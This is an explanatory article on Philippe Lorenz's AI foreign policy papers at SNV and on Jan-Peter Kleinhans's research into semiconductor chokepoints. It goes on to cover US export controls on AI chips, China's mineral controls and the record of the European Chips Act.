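# Philippe Lorenz and the SNV/interface research on AI chips, semiconductor supply chains and European strategy

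## Philippe Lorenz's own writing on AI hardware

Philippe Lorenz is a policy researcher who led the project on artificial intelligence and foreign policy at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin technology policy think tank now called interface. The project published advice for German and European diplomats between 2018 and 2021. Lorenz and his co-authors counted hardware, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, among the things a country needs to build AI. Other researchers at SNV, especially Jan-Peter Kleinhans, studied who makes what in the chip industry, where Europe depends on others, and whether public money can change that. The two lines of work overlapped in time, so it is easy to credit one person with the other's findings.

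Lorenz studied law in Passau and international relations at the Rhine-Waal University of Applied Sciences in Kleve. Before AI, he worked on the digital economy's effects on German jobs and the country's energy transition, according to *Philippe Lorenz*, a speaker biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that held an event on AI and diplomacy in January 2019. The German Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation, a private German foundation, funded the SNV project. The Foreign Office's role helps explain why the project's papers deal with a foreign ministry's questions.

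### From a design file to a working chip

Nearly all the computing time of a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, goes into a few linear algebra operations, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion small multiplications. The million entries of the result do not depend on one another, so a machine with enough circuits can compute many of them at once. A laptop's central processing unit (CPU) has perhaps a dozen powerful cores, which suit varied instructions that arrive one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores. Engineers developed it to compute the pixels of a screen in parallel, and matrix multiplication can be split up in the same way. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) leaves out the graphics functions and devotes most of its circuitry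 to matrix multiplication.

Chip production has three steps. In design, engineers use specialised software to work out the circuit and save it as a set of files. In fabrication, a factory, or fab, prints the circuit in layers onto silicon discs called wafers. In assembly, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests the pieces and mounts each good one in a housing that connects it to power, memory and the rest of the computer. A firm that does all three steps itself is an integrated device manufacturer, and Intel is the usual example. A fabless company designs chips and pays others to make them. A foundry fabricates chips that its customers have designed.

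Foundries sell their manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, which they label in nanometres (7nm, 5nm, 2nm). The number once matched the length of part of the transistor but no longer measures anything on the chip. A smaller label still means that more transistors fit on the same area and that each calculation uses less power. The most advanced nodes in production at any time make up the leading edge, and AI chips for data centres use nodes at or near it.

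Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip in AI data centres, shows how the work is divided among companies. Nvidia, a fabless company in California, designed it. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes it on a variant of its 5nm generation, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest patterns. TSMC also does the critical part of the packaging, placing the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared slice of silicon. Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chip into boards and servers. A European company that wants to use an H100 will often rent it by the hour from an American cloud provider.

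Very few firms operate at each of these stages. Nvidia holds an estimated 88 per cent of the world market in GPUs for AI and TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over 60 per cent of the large-scale cloud market. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American defence think tank, listed only TSMC, Intel and Samsung as owners of factories that could make a modern GPU.

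### Two papers from 2018

Lorenz's first paper in this line of work grew out of a workshop that SNV held in September 2017 with the Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, Scott, Heumann and Lorenz (2018) argued that foreign ministries should treat AI as part of their ordinary business, using the tools they already had. Embassies, the tool ministries knew best, gave them a network of people on the spot who could report on AI markets and government programmes as they report on elections.

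The January 2018 paper covers hardware only briefly. In a passage on Europe's quarrels with foreign technology firms, its three authors wrote that the most advanced "AI-powered hardware and software solutions" for future industry did not come from Europe. They cited a market survey of eleven software platforms for internet-connected devices, which is weak support for a claim about hardware. The context also suggests that they were thinking of finished products and network equipment more than processors. Their four proposals for economic foreign policy dealt with labour markets, unstable regions, foreign takeovers of AI firms and rules for data. Export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods abroad, appear instead in the chapter on autonomous weapons. The authors saw them as a way to keep dangerous things from others, and did not mention that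 a government might use them to keep chips from a rival or from Europe.

Six months later, *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues, 2018) gave hardware its own section, the fullest treatment of chips in any work that carries Lorenz's name. Lorenz was the last of four authors, with Dietmar Harhoff, who directed a Max Planck institute for innovation research, Stefan Heumann, who sat on SNV's management board, and Nicola Jentzsch. All four signed the whole paper, so the hardware section cannot be attributed to Lorenz alone. The paper came out in July and is the English version of *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, which the same four published that May, while the German government was drafting its own AI strategy.

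Harhoff and colleagues argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, needs GPUs, and that American companies dominate the GPU market while Chinese ones are catching up fast. Europe, they wrote, has a few firms in the field, including NXP, STMicroelectronics, the British designer ARM and start-ups such as Graphcore, but none that can really compete with the Americans. European companies therefore get their computing power from American clouds, and Harhoff and colleagues considered this acceptable as long as the service stayed "accessible and affordable". They added that companies with large GPU installations of their own do research faster and also attract university researchers who leave to work on the machines.

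The ZTE case turned this industrial complaint into a matter of foreign policy. In April 2018 the US Department of Commerce stopped American firms from selling chips and other components to the Chinese telecoms supplier, after finding that it had responded to earlier penalties for breaking Iran sanctions with inadequate measures and lies. The ban severely damaged ZTE, and President Trump then tied it to his trade dispute with China. Harhoff and colleagues called the case a "wake-up call" for the EU, which also relied on American technology and could come under the same pressure.

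The warning was early and sound, but the paper's account of the chip industry has a large gap because it stops at the designers. The hardware section lists twelve American "chip producers and tech companies", of which only Intel ran its own leading-edge fabs, and it mentions neither TSMC nor ASML. A reader would conclude that Europe's chips depend on Washington, and perhaps one day on Beijing, without learning that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Xilinx, all on the list, relied on Taiwan for their best processors, or that Taiwan's factories could not run without a Dutch supplier. The paper also makes smaller mistakes. It describes Google's TPU as a kind of GPU and lists fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning and publishes software, as a hardware company.

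*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018) offered the wider view at the time. It described chips as the product of an international chain of design, fabrication and deployment, and pointed out that governments could influence AI through industrial and trade policy affecting that chain.

The outline also offers few remedies for hardware. Harhoff and colleagues proposed shared data pools with tiered prices, and publicly funded laboratories where small firms could try out AI cheaply. But on hardware they asked how Germany could secure access in the medium and long term, and left the answer to the government.

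Events have since tested their condition about the cloud. A May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) described AI companies that could not get enough chips. Anthropic had tightened usage limits on its Claude models at peak hours, and Google's chief executive called the company supply constrained. The rental price of the H100 had risen, although the cost of computing power normally falls steeply as better chips arrive. Computing power became less affordable because demand exceeded supply, which had nothing to do with ZTE and affected American customers as well as European ones. A strategy that guards only against a hostile government would not have covered this kind of shortage.

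### Four inputs and three stages of company

The framework most closely tied to Lorenz's name comes from *Demystifying AI and AI Companies*, a 36-page paper from July 2019 that he wrote with Kate Saslow, the SNV project's manager. It was meant for readers in foreign ministries who, in their view, kept debating AI without a clear idea of what it was. Lorenz and Saslow narrowed the subject to machine learning and broke that down into four inputs: data, software, hardware and human talent. They then sorted AI companies by capability into three stages, from early-stage ventures to larger companies that use AI and finally to AI platforms.

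The job they gave to diplomats connects the two halves. Embassies were to collect information on where the four inputs are located and what the companies are doing, and the foreign ministry would share it with the rest of the government. This is the reporting network from the January 2018 paper, with a list of things to report added. In their abstract, Lorenz and Saslow single out the worry that foreign buyers might take over domestic AI companies. They also promise to explain why each input matters, including hardware, but the abstract contains no chipmaker's name and no claim about Europe's position.

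Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) addressed dependence more directly in its project description, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*. Under the heading of trade and economic policy, SNV wrote that American and Chinese technology giants led in data, hardware, software and talent, and asked how relying on other states for these inputs would affect Europe's ability to develop competitive AI products. It also mentioned export control and the screening of foreign investment, which foreign ministries could already use but had not yet applied to AI. The project did not yet have an analysis of the industry to connect these tools to the concern about dependence.

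Officials can use the scheme as a checklist. If an attaché hears that a foreign group wants to buy a local start-up, the four inputs help in deciding what to ask, such as whether the buyer wants the engineers, the data or a chip design. The three stages give a rough idea of how much is at stake. Without such a list, the topics of embassy reports on AI would depend on that week's news.

Measuring dependence also requires finding out how many suppliers exist for a given part, how long a customer would need to switch, and which government could stop the sale. A single "hardware" heading groups Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together, although Europe buys what Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, while TSMC buys from Europe's ASML. The three company stages don't help much either, because a foundry is not an AI company and has no obvious place among them. The reporting network is weakest in Taiwan, where it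 matters most for chips, because Germany has no embassy in Taipei, only a German Institute that does much of an embassy's work.

Others tried to go further by attaching numbers or verdicts to their categories. That August, the Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, published a value chain for machine learning with regional figures. It used mobile phone subscriptions as an indicator of how far a region could still expand its data collection, and found 97.1 per 100 users in the United States against 29.7 in Africa. These figures make it possible to rank regions, though phone subscriptions are a rough guide to usable training data.

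In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divided the field into eight layers and compared the G7 countries and their partners with China in each. They judged the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the two sides level in AI models. Neither energy nor raw materials has a heading among Lorenz and Saslow's four inputs, so an embassy working from their 2019 list could easily have overlooked both. For a reader in Berlin, the drawback of the newer scheme is that it counts German customers and American suppliers as one bloc, so the Western lead it shows hides the dependence that troubled Harhoff and colleagues in 2018.

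A scheme of this type only lists inputs, so it cannot be used to test a policy. Whether a subsidised factory would make Europe safer, for example, depends on its cost, its customers and when it opens, none of which the list includes.

### Who wrote SNV's chip research

Lorenz's project did not follow up on hardware with a study of chips. The publication list on Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* page has eight titles, from the German outline of July 2018 to a paper on technical standards for AI in August 2021. The papers in between cover national AI strategies, human rights, AI in Africa, international standards bodies and American federal policy.

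In September 2023, Lorenz published *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* with the OECD (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023). Its abstract covers jobs, copyright, bias and disinformation. The OECD's summary of the paper mentions computing once, as a burden on the environment. Neither text mentions the shortage of Nvidia chips, although the paper appeared ten months after ChatGPT's release, when companies were scrambling to buy them.

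Kleinhans and his co-authors, not Lorenz, wrote SNV's research on chip chokepoints, subsidies and shortages. Kleinhans co-wrote its 2020 primer on the semiconductor value chain and wrote its 2021 paper on plans for a 2nm fab in Europe. *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena, 2022) examined the European Commission's plan to have governments monitor chip supply chains for signs of the next shortage.

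## Supply chain maps and the test of US export controls

SNV's analysis of the chip industry came from a separate project on technology and geopolitics. The German Foreign Office helped fund it too, along with Dutch, Finnish and Swedish government bodies. The project's October 2020 primer, by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Nurzat Baisakova, had much the same readers as Lorenz's papers, officials without a technical background. But Kleinhans and Baisakova wanted to know who sells each thing that goes into a chip, and whether a customer could buy it from anyone else.

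### How the primer maps the industry

Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020), in *The global semiconductor value chain*, listed the three steps of production and the inputs each one needs, such as specialised software and licensed blocks of ready-made circuitry for design, and machines, chemicals and wafers for fabrication. For each step and input, they gave the main companies, their home countries and their shares of sales or capacity, mostly for 2019. They also marked the "choke points", which they defined as steps with only one or two suppliers in the world.

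In practice they stretched that definition. Design software has three large suppliers, but all three operate from the United States, so the US government can cut a customer off from all of them at once. For a foreign ministry, the number of governments that control a product's supply matters more than the number of companies that sell it.

Nvidia's engineers, for example, cannot lay out the tens of billions of transistors in a data-centre chip by hand, so they rely on the American software to place, simulate and check them. They also have to choose a factory early, because a design fits only one manufacturing process. Moving a chip from Samsung's 7nm process to TSMC's means redesigning almost all of it, which takes years, so Samsung would be little help to Nvidia in a sudden crisis.

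TSMC in turn depends on ASML for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, and some EUV parts have only one supplier in the world. ASML also depends on its customers in South Korea and Taiwan, which accounted for almost 64 per cent of its sales in 2019. The processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

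| Step | Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, all in the US, dominate | The same three; Mentor is now Siemens EDA |
| AI chip design | No dominant architecture, over 100 designers | Nvidia has an estimated 88% of AI GPUs |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC has over 50% of the market | TSMC has about 70%, and over 90% of the most advanced chips |
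| EUV lithography | ASML is the only supplier | ASML is the only supplier |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have 95% of DRAM | The same three make nearly all high-bandwidth memory |

The TRENDS Group estimated the 88 and 90 per cent figures, and the market research firm TrendForce based the 70 per cent figure on foundry revenue in mid-2025. The companies have hardly changed since 2020, though TSMC has pulled further ahead of its rivals.

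Kleinhans and Baisakova concluded that no country, including the United States, comes close to making chips on its own. Europe is strong in supplying the factories, with ASML's machines, chemicals from BASF and Merck, and wafers from Siltronic, so a European government could seriously damage TSMC by withholding these supplies. But it could not get a GPU made at home, because Europe is weak in chip design and leading-edge fabrication.

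They drew three policy aims from this. Governments should secure access to foreign suppliers through trade and foreign policy, build leverage by supporting domestic companies that others depend on, and make the chain more resilient by spreading out production now concentrated in one place. The last two can conflict. ASML's monopoly gives Europe leverage because nobody else can build the machine, but for the same reason a fire at ASML would hurt every leading-edge chipmaker. Kleinhans and Baisakova left such choices to later papers.

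### The AI chip market in 2020

The primer's judgement on AI chips has not held up. According to the primer, machine learning was so new that no architecture dominated, and more than 100 companies were designing chips for it. That number came from a public list of designers, which contained no sales figures. In *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress, Kleinhans (2022) later reported that Nvidia had held more than 80 per cent of the market for AI accelerators in data centres in 2020, the year the primer came out.

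The mistake stems partly from how Kleinhans and Baisakova defined AI chips. They classed them as application-specific circuits, built for one kind of task, and cited Lorenz and Saslow's 2019 paper there. Nvidia's GPUs are more general than that, so the passage about AI chips left out the company that sold most of them.

Nvidia owed its lead to software as well as hardware. In 2007 it released CUDA, a system that let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Five years later three researchers in Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards, and other laboratories copied them. Nvidia then wrote libraries of optimized routines for neural networks, and the popular programming tools for AI came to rely on them. A rival's chip may multiply matrices just as fast, but its buyer has to adapt and debug years of code.

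The primer describes this kind of lock-in for the x86 processors in personal computers, but does not apply the point to AI. Kleinhans and Baisakova explained that competitors to x86 have to persuade software developers to invest in another architecture.

They were right, though, that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba and Tesla had begun designing their own chips, and companies of that size can afford to write their own software. Google now trains its Gemini models on its TPUs. This gives Nvidia real competition but does little for a European buyer, since the strongest challengers, like Nvidia, are American and use TSMC.

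### The argument that interdependence makes controls work

If every advanced chip needs parts and tools from several countries, a government that controls one of those parts or tools can stop production. The United States has extended this power through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American machines or software can fall under US export controls even if it never enters the United States.

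Kleinhans and Baisakova drew on three cases. From 2019 the US government cut Huawei off from American design software and forbade foundries to use American machines to make its chips. Huawei's design arm had been large enough to rank among the world's top five fabless companies, but the software ban made it "almost impossible" for it to design modern chips. In 2018 the US banned exports to Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker accused of stealing from Micron. The ban largely ended the company's technical progress. In July 2019 Japan restricted sales to South Korea of chemicals that Korean factories needed. Korean industry responded by investing in its own supply, an early sign that using a chokepoint can weaken it.

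Lee and Kleinhans (2021) addressed that problem in *Mapping China’s semiconductor ecosystem in global context*. Lee worked at MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China. They divided the industry into eight steps and inputs and scored each on nine criteria, including profit, difficulty of entry, military use and whether one country could use its market share against another. Newcomers to manufacturing equipment face substantial barriers and relatively low returns, but Lee and Kleinhans expected China to invest heavily in it because the United States and its allies could use it as a chokepoint. In their view, this investment would help create a competitor and so end the threat of a cut-off.

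In June 2022 Kleinhans told the American commission that export controls certainly disrupt the company they target, but that their effect on China's industry as a whole was debatable. He argued that broad controls would also hurt the countries that imposed them, because China bought more than 30 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and its orders helped pay for the research that kept Western suppliers ahead. Chinese customers who feared a sudden ban would look for other suppliers, and Beijing would have more reason to fund those suppliers.

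Kleinhans therefore recommended "minimal viable cooperation", meaning enough continued trade that China would still have something to lose. He asked the commission whether it would prefer a Chinese industry that is mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that competes in some markets but still needs Western technology. The case for broad controls depends on preferring the first, and on China staying behind.

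### Controls on China since October 2022

Four months later the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with links between chips slow enough to stay just inside the limits. A revision in October 2023 restricted the H800 too and extended the licence requirement for equipment to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions on chipmaking machines that year. Nvidia designed another, much weaker chip for China, the H20.

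American policy on the H20 then changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which in effect stopped sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed with Nvidia to take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

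*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. Since January 2026 the bureau has decided case by case on sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China, where it previously presumed refusal. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States. The seller must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American customers or take factory capacity from them. The rule does not stop Chinese orders from displacing European ones.

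### What the rules mean for European buyers

The clearest warning for Europe came in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then exempted some countries or eased their terms. This divided the EU's single market, and no consultation with Brussels changed that outcome. Ten EU states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were among 18 favoured allies. The other 17 EU states, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were each limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explained that companies from the US and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere.

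The rule never took effect in practice. Allies and industry protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The worldwide requirement remained law until its formal repeal 18 months later. In the meantime, European buyers depended on what the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) called a "non-enforcement policy", which an official could have ended without issuing a new rule.

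The repeal was part of a new set of controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It extends the earlier rules, which covered chips that Chinese companies bought, to chips that they rent. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

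The threshold is low enough that about 760 H100 chips reach it. Morrison Foerster give it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units. A cloud company in Frankfurt that already rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers has until mid-February 2027 to obtain an American licence or "face future export restrictions".

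European companies are also at a disadvantage abroad. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports, but a European cloud provider building in Malaysia is not. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described Senate bills that would go further and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. ASML gives Europe leverage over the rest of the industry, but such a law would let Washington decide how Europe uses it.

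### Did the controls hold China back?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the best test of SNV's forecasts. In 2020 Kleinhans and Baisakova wrote that its progress to 7nm depended largely on whether the US blacklisted it, which would cut it off from American machines. The US blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, and in 2021 Kleinhans doubted that it would manage 7nm within three to five years.

It took far less time. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported that SMIC's customer MinerVa dated production of a cryptocurrency-mining chip to July 2021. Analysts who took the chip apart identified the process as 7nm. Eleven months after that production date, Kleinhans told the American commission that China had no factories below 10nm. According to the analysis quoted in eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights*, SMIC needed two years to get from 14nm to 7nm,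 while TSMC needed three years for a comparable step and Samsung needed five.

SMIC made its 7nm chips without EUV. Older lithography machines can print 7nm features if the factory exposes the same layer several times, which adds work and more chances for error. SemiAnalysis pointed out that almost all the equipment for SMIC's 14nm process could also be used for 7nm, and complained that American officials had kept licensing sales freely. The primer's map was accurate, since it described EUV as essential only below 7nm. The forecast failed because SMIC got more than expected out of the machines it could still buy.

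Making a few such chips is much easier than making them in large numbers. TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* predicted that SMIC's capacity would be very limited. That soon looked too cautious for phones, because Huawei put a 7nm SMIC processor into a mass-market model in August 2023. AI chips are harder to mass-produce because they are much larger. The mining chip measured 19 square millimetres and an H100 measures about 814, so a stray defect is some forty times as likely to land on any given H100. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had a policy to defend, but even twice that number would be small compared with the millions Nvidia sells.

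Chinese companies made up part of the difference abroad. Associated Press described Megaspeed as a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Nobody knows how many chips reached China this way. But buyers would hardly pay to route chips through other countries if Huawei could supply them at home, so the smuggling is evidence that the controls can be evaded but still constrain Chinese buyers.

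A map of suppliers describes the industry at one moment and can't show how companies will behave once a government uses it. In early 2020, Chinese firms began stockpiling chips and equipment because they feared they would be next after Huawei, which Kleinhans thought may have worsened the global shortage. China's share of ASML's sales rose to more than a third in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought the older machines while they still could. The memory industry adapted too. The ban that crippled Fujian Jinhua left a second Chinese company, CXMT, free to build on patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer. In 2020 Kleinhans and Baisakova judged CXMT to be several generations behind, but it has since become the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM.

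On balance, the controls have limited how much computing power China can make or buy, but have done much less to limit what its engineers can learn. They have not given the US a clear lead in AI either. Goujon and colleagues judged US and Chinese models to be level in 2026. Chinese models might have been more advanced without the controls, but the available evidence is not enough to tell.

### China's controls on minerals

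China responded by using its own chokepoints further up the supply chain. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. China refines nearly all the world's gallium. In 2020 Kleinhans and Baisakova mentioned wafers made with gallium but did not trace where the metal comes from. In 2022 Kleinhans warned the American commission that China held dominant positions in rare earth metals, circuit boards and final assembly, and called a narrow view of the chip industry "ill-advised".

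China and the United States used the two kinds of control against each other in 2025. In April China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In late May Washington told the three design software companies, the strongest American chokepoint on the 2020 map, to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban about six weeks later as part of a deal in which Beijing agreed to resume rare earth exports. In October China announced far wider rare earth controls, then suspended them for a year after Washington shelved a rule extending its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Europe was not a party to either deal, but the April licence requirements applied to its companies too, and by June several European car-parts makers had stopped production lines because they lacked magnets.

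## The case against a leading-edge European fab and the record of the Chips Act

Foreign controls like these are one reason governments want chips made at home. In March 2021 the European Commission's 2030 Digital Compass called for Europe to make a fifth of the world's chips and to have fabs that could make 2nm chips, which nobody yet sold. Soon afterwards, in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe*, Kleinhans (2021) called the 2nm fab a bad investment because he thought it would never find enough customers, though he did not object to spending public money on chips.

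### Who would order the chips

Europe had fallen behind. Between 2010 and 2020 its wafer capacity, the number of wafers its fabs can process in a month, grew by 18 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in Taiwan and 205 per cent in China. Its share of world spending on chipmaking equipment fell from nearly 12 per cent in 2003 to 3 per cent in 2020. Almost half of its capacity was at 180nm or larger, technology more than 20 years old, and none was below 10nm.

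The Commission treated the lack of leading-edge fabs as Europe's main weakness, while Kleinhans attributed it mostly to sensible business decisions. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sell to carmakers and machine builders, who need sensors and chips that switch high currents. Smaller transistors do little for these products, so the companies invested in new materials such as silicon carbide. Demand for leading-edge chips came from makers of phones and laptops, and Europe had few of those left.

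A foundry depends on orders from chip designers, and in 2021 only a handful of EU companies designed chips for 7nm or 5nm. Kleinhans named NXP, STMicroelectronics, Ericsson and start-ups such as SiPearl. In one forecast for that year, all the smaller customers, including the Europeans, together accounted for 6 per cent of the world's 7nm wafers and 8 per cent of its 5nm wafers. Europe's share of the fabless market had halved in ten years, to 2 per cent, while American companies had 65 per cent.

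A European fab would therefore need American customers, and Kleinhans saw no reason for them to use it. TSMC and Samsung were already planning advanced fabs in the United States. If TSMC also built one in Europe, its customers could at least use the same design in both places. A fab run by a European consortium would have its own process, so a customer would have to redesign its chip for a single factory with no track record.

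This part of the argument has held up well. TSMC has made 4nm chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Nvidia is among its customers there. Samsung's new subsidised fab in Texas reportedly fell behind schedule because it had no major customer until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. The US has more chip designers than any other country, so a subsidised fab in Europe would probably take even longer to find customers.

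Kleinhans's security argument has held up less well. He wrote that if relying on Taiwan and South Korea was a risk, Europe could most likely reduce it by buying from fabs in the United States. That was reasonable in 2021, but in January 2025 the US government announced limits on AI chip exports to 17 EU states.

### Why a fab has to stay full

Kleinhans estimated that a 5nm fab would cost close to $20 billion to build and more than $1 billion a year to run. Most of the money goes on machines, which the owner has to pay off within a few years, before the next generation arrives. The cost per wafer therefore depends heavily on how fully the machines are used.

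The table below illustrates this with round numbers for a hypothetical fab. In this example, the owner spreads the $20 billion over five years, the fab can process 600,000 wafers a year, and the $1 billion in running costs stays the same however many it processes.

| Illustration | Wafers a year | Fixed cost a year | Fixed cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% full | 570,000 | $5 billion | about $8,800 |
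| 50% full | 300,000 | $5 billion | about $16,700 |
| 50% full, state pays half the building cost | 300,000 | $3 billion | $10,000 |

Even with a $10 billion subsidy, the half-empty fab has higher costs per wafer than a full fab with no subsidy. In 2020 UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, kept its fabs 93 to 99 per cent full, and analysts expected TSMC and Samsung to match or exceed that rate at 7nm. These economics had driven nearly every other foundry out of leading-edge production. By 2021 more than ten foundries offered 40nm or older processes, but only TSMC and Samsung successfully ran 7nm or below.

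High utilisation also prevents a fab from serving as an emergency reserve. In 2020 carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a long slump. When they tried to order again, the foundries were full of orders for consumer electronics. Kleinhans argued that a European foundry would have been just as full. Most car chips don't use leading-edge processes anyway.

He concluded that Europe should build up chip design first and think about leading-edge fabs later. If governments wanted to pay for fabs now, they should choose ones making chips at 14nm and above, which European companies could use. But good designers don't need a fab nearby, which weakens this advice. Nvidia grew while ordering its chips from Taiwan, and a European Nvidia would probably do the same. Europe would then gain a valuable industry and some bargaining power as a customer, while still depending on Taiwan for its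 chips.

### The Chips Act and the dispute over monitoring

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, has three pillars. The first funds research, shared design tools and pilot lines, where companies can try out new processes before mass production. The second lets governments subsidise factories that are the first of their kind in Europe. The third sets up supply chain monitoring and emergency powers, including the power to make certain factories fill urgent orders first. The act kept the target of 20 per cent of world production by 2030. It was meant to bring in €43 billion of public investment, but the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion of that and national governments decided on the rest, according to *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel.

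SNV objected to the monitoring in June 2022, when the act was still a draft. The draft's warning signs included price jumps and changes in forecast demand. Kleinhans and colleagues pointed out that specialist firms' one-year forecasts of the chip market were wrong by about 6 per cent on average. Every firm in their comparison had predicted growth for 2015, but the market shrank. Chip companies also had little reason to share sensitive data. When the US Department of Commerce asked for such information in 2021, only 44 of the 164 replies came from chip companies. Even if a ministry foresaw a shortage, it could not redesign a product or move production elsewhere.

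They wanted carmakers and other customers to monitor their own supplies. They argued that governments should instead map long-term dependencies, which change slowly, and use the map to decide on foreign takeovers and export restrictions.

The Nexperia crisis of autumn 2025 is a good argument for mapping supply chains. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips, many of them for cars. The Dutch government froze its assets after the company began to transfer production know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of Nexperia chips made from Hamburg wafers that are cut and packaged in Dongguan, China. Carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. A map of where the Hamburg wafers went would have shown the Dutch how China could retaliate, whereas a demand forecast would not have predicted any of this.

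### What the Chips Act achieved

Subsidies came slowly at first. When the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined the act in 2025, the European Commission had approved four of a possible 13 first-of-a-kind plants. By November 2026 it had approved more than 20, bringing in over €33 billion of public and private money, according to the Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. The Commission's June 2026 proposal for a new act gives a higher figure, €52 billion, perhaps because it includes investments outside these decisions. Bruegel put the state aid alone at €13.75 billion in late 2025. The US Department of Commerce had awarded $33.7 billion in grants by January 2025.

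*The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reviewed the Commission's evaluation of the act. Annual investment was about five times its earlier level, and the evaluators expected European capacity to grow by 38 per cent by 2030. World capacity should grow about as fast, which would leave Europe's share at roughly 8 per cent. The auditors cited a Commission forecast that Europe's share would be 11.7 per cent in 2030, measured by revenue across the whole value chain. They judged the strategy "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach 20 per cent.

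Missing the target is weak evidence for Kleinhans's argument, which concerned one kind of fab. Slow approvals, larger subsidies elsewhere and the Commission's small share of the money would have held Europe back even with plenty of customers. The auditors also criticised the Commission for proposing the act without a full impact assessment or an evaluation of its 2013 chip strategy, which had also fallen short. But they found that the act may not have taken enough account of what European industry buys, which does support Kleinhans.

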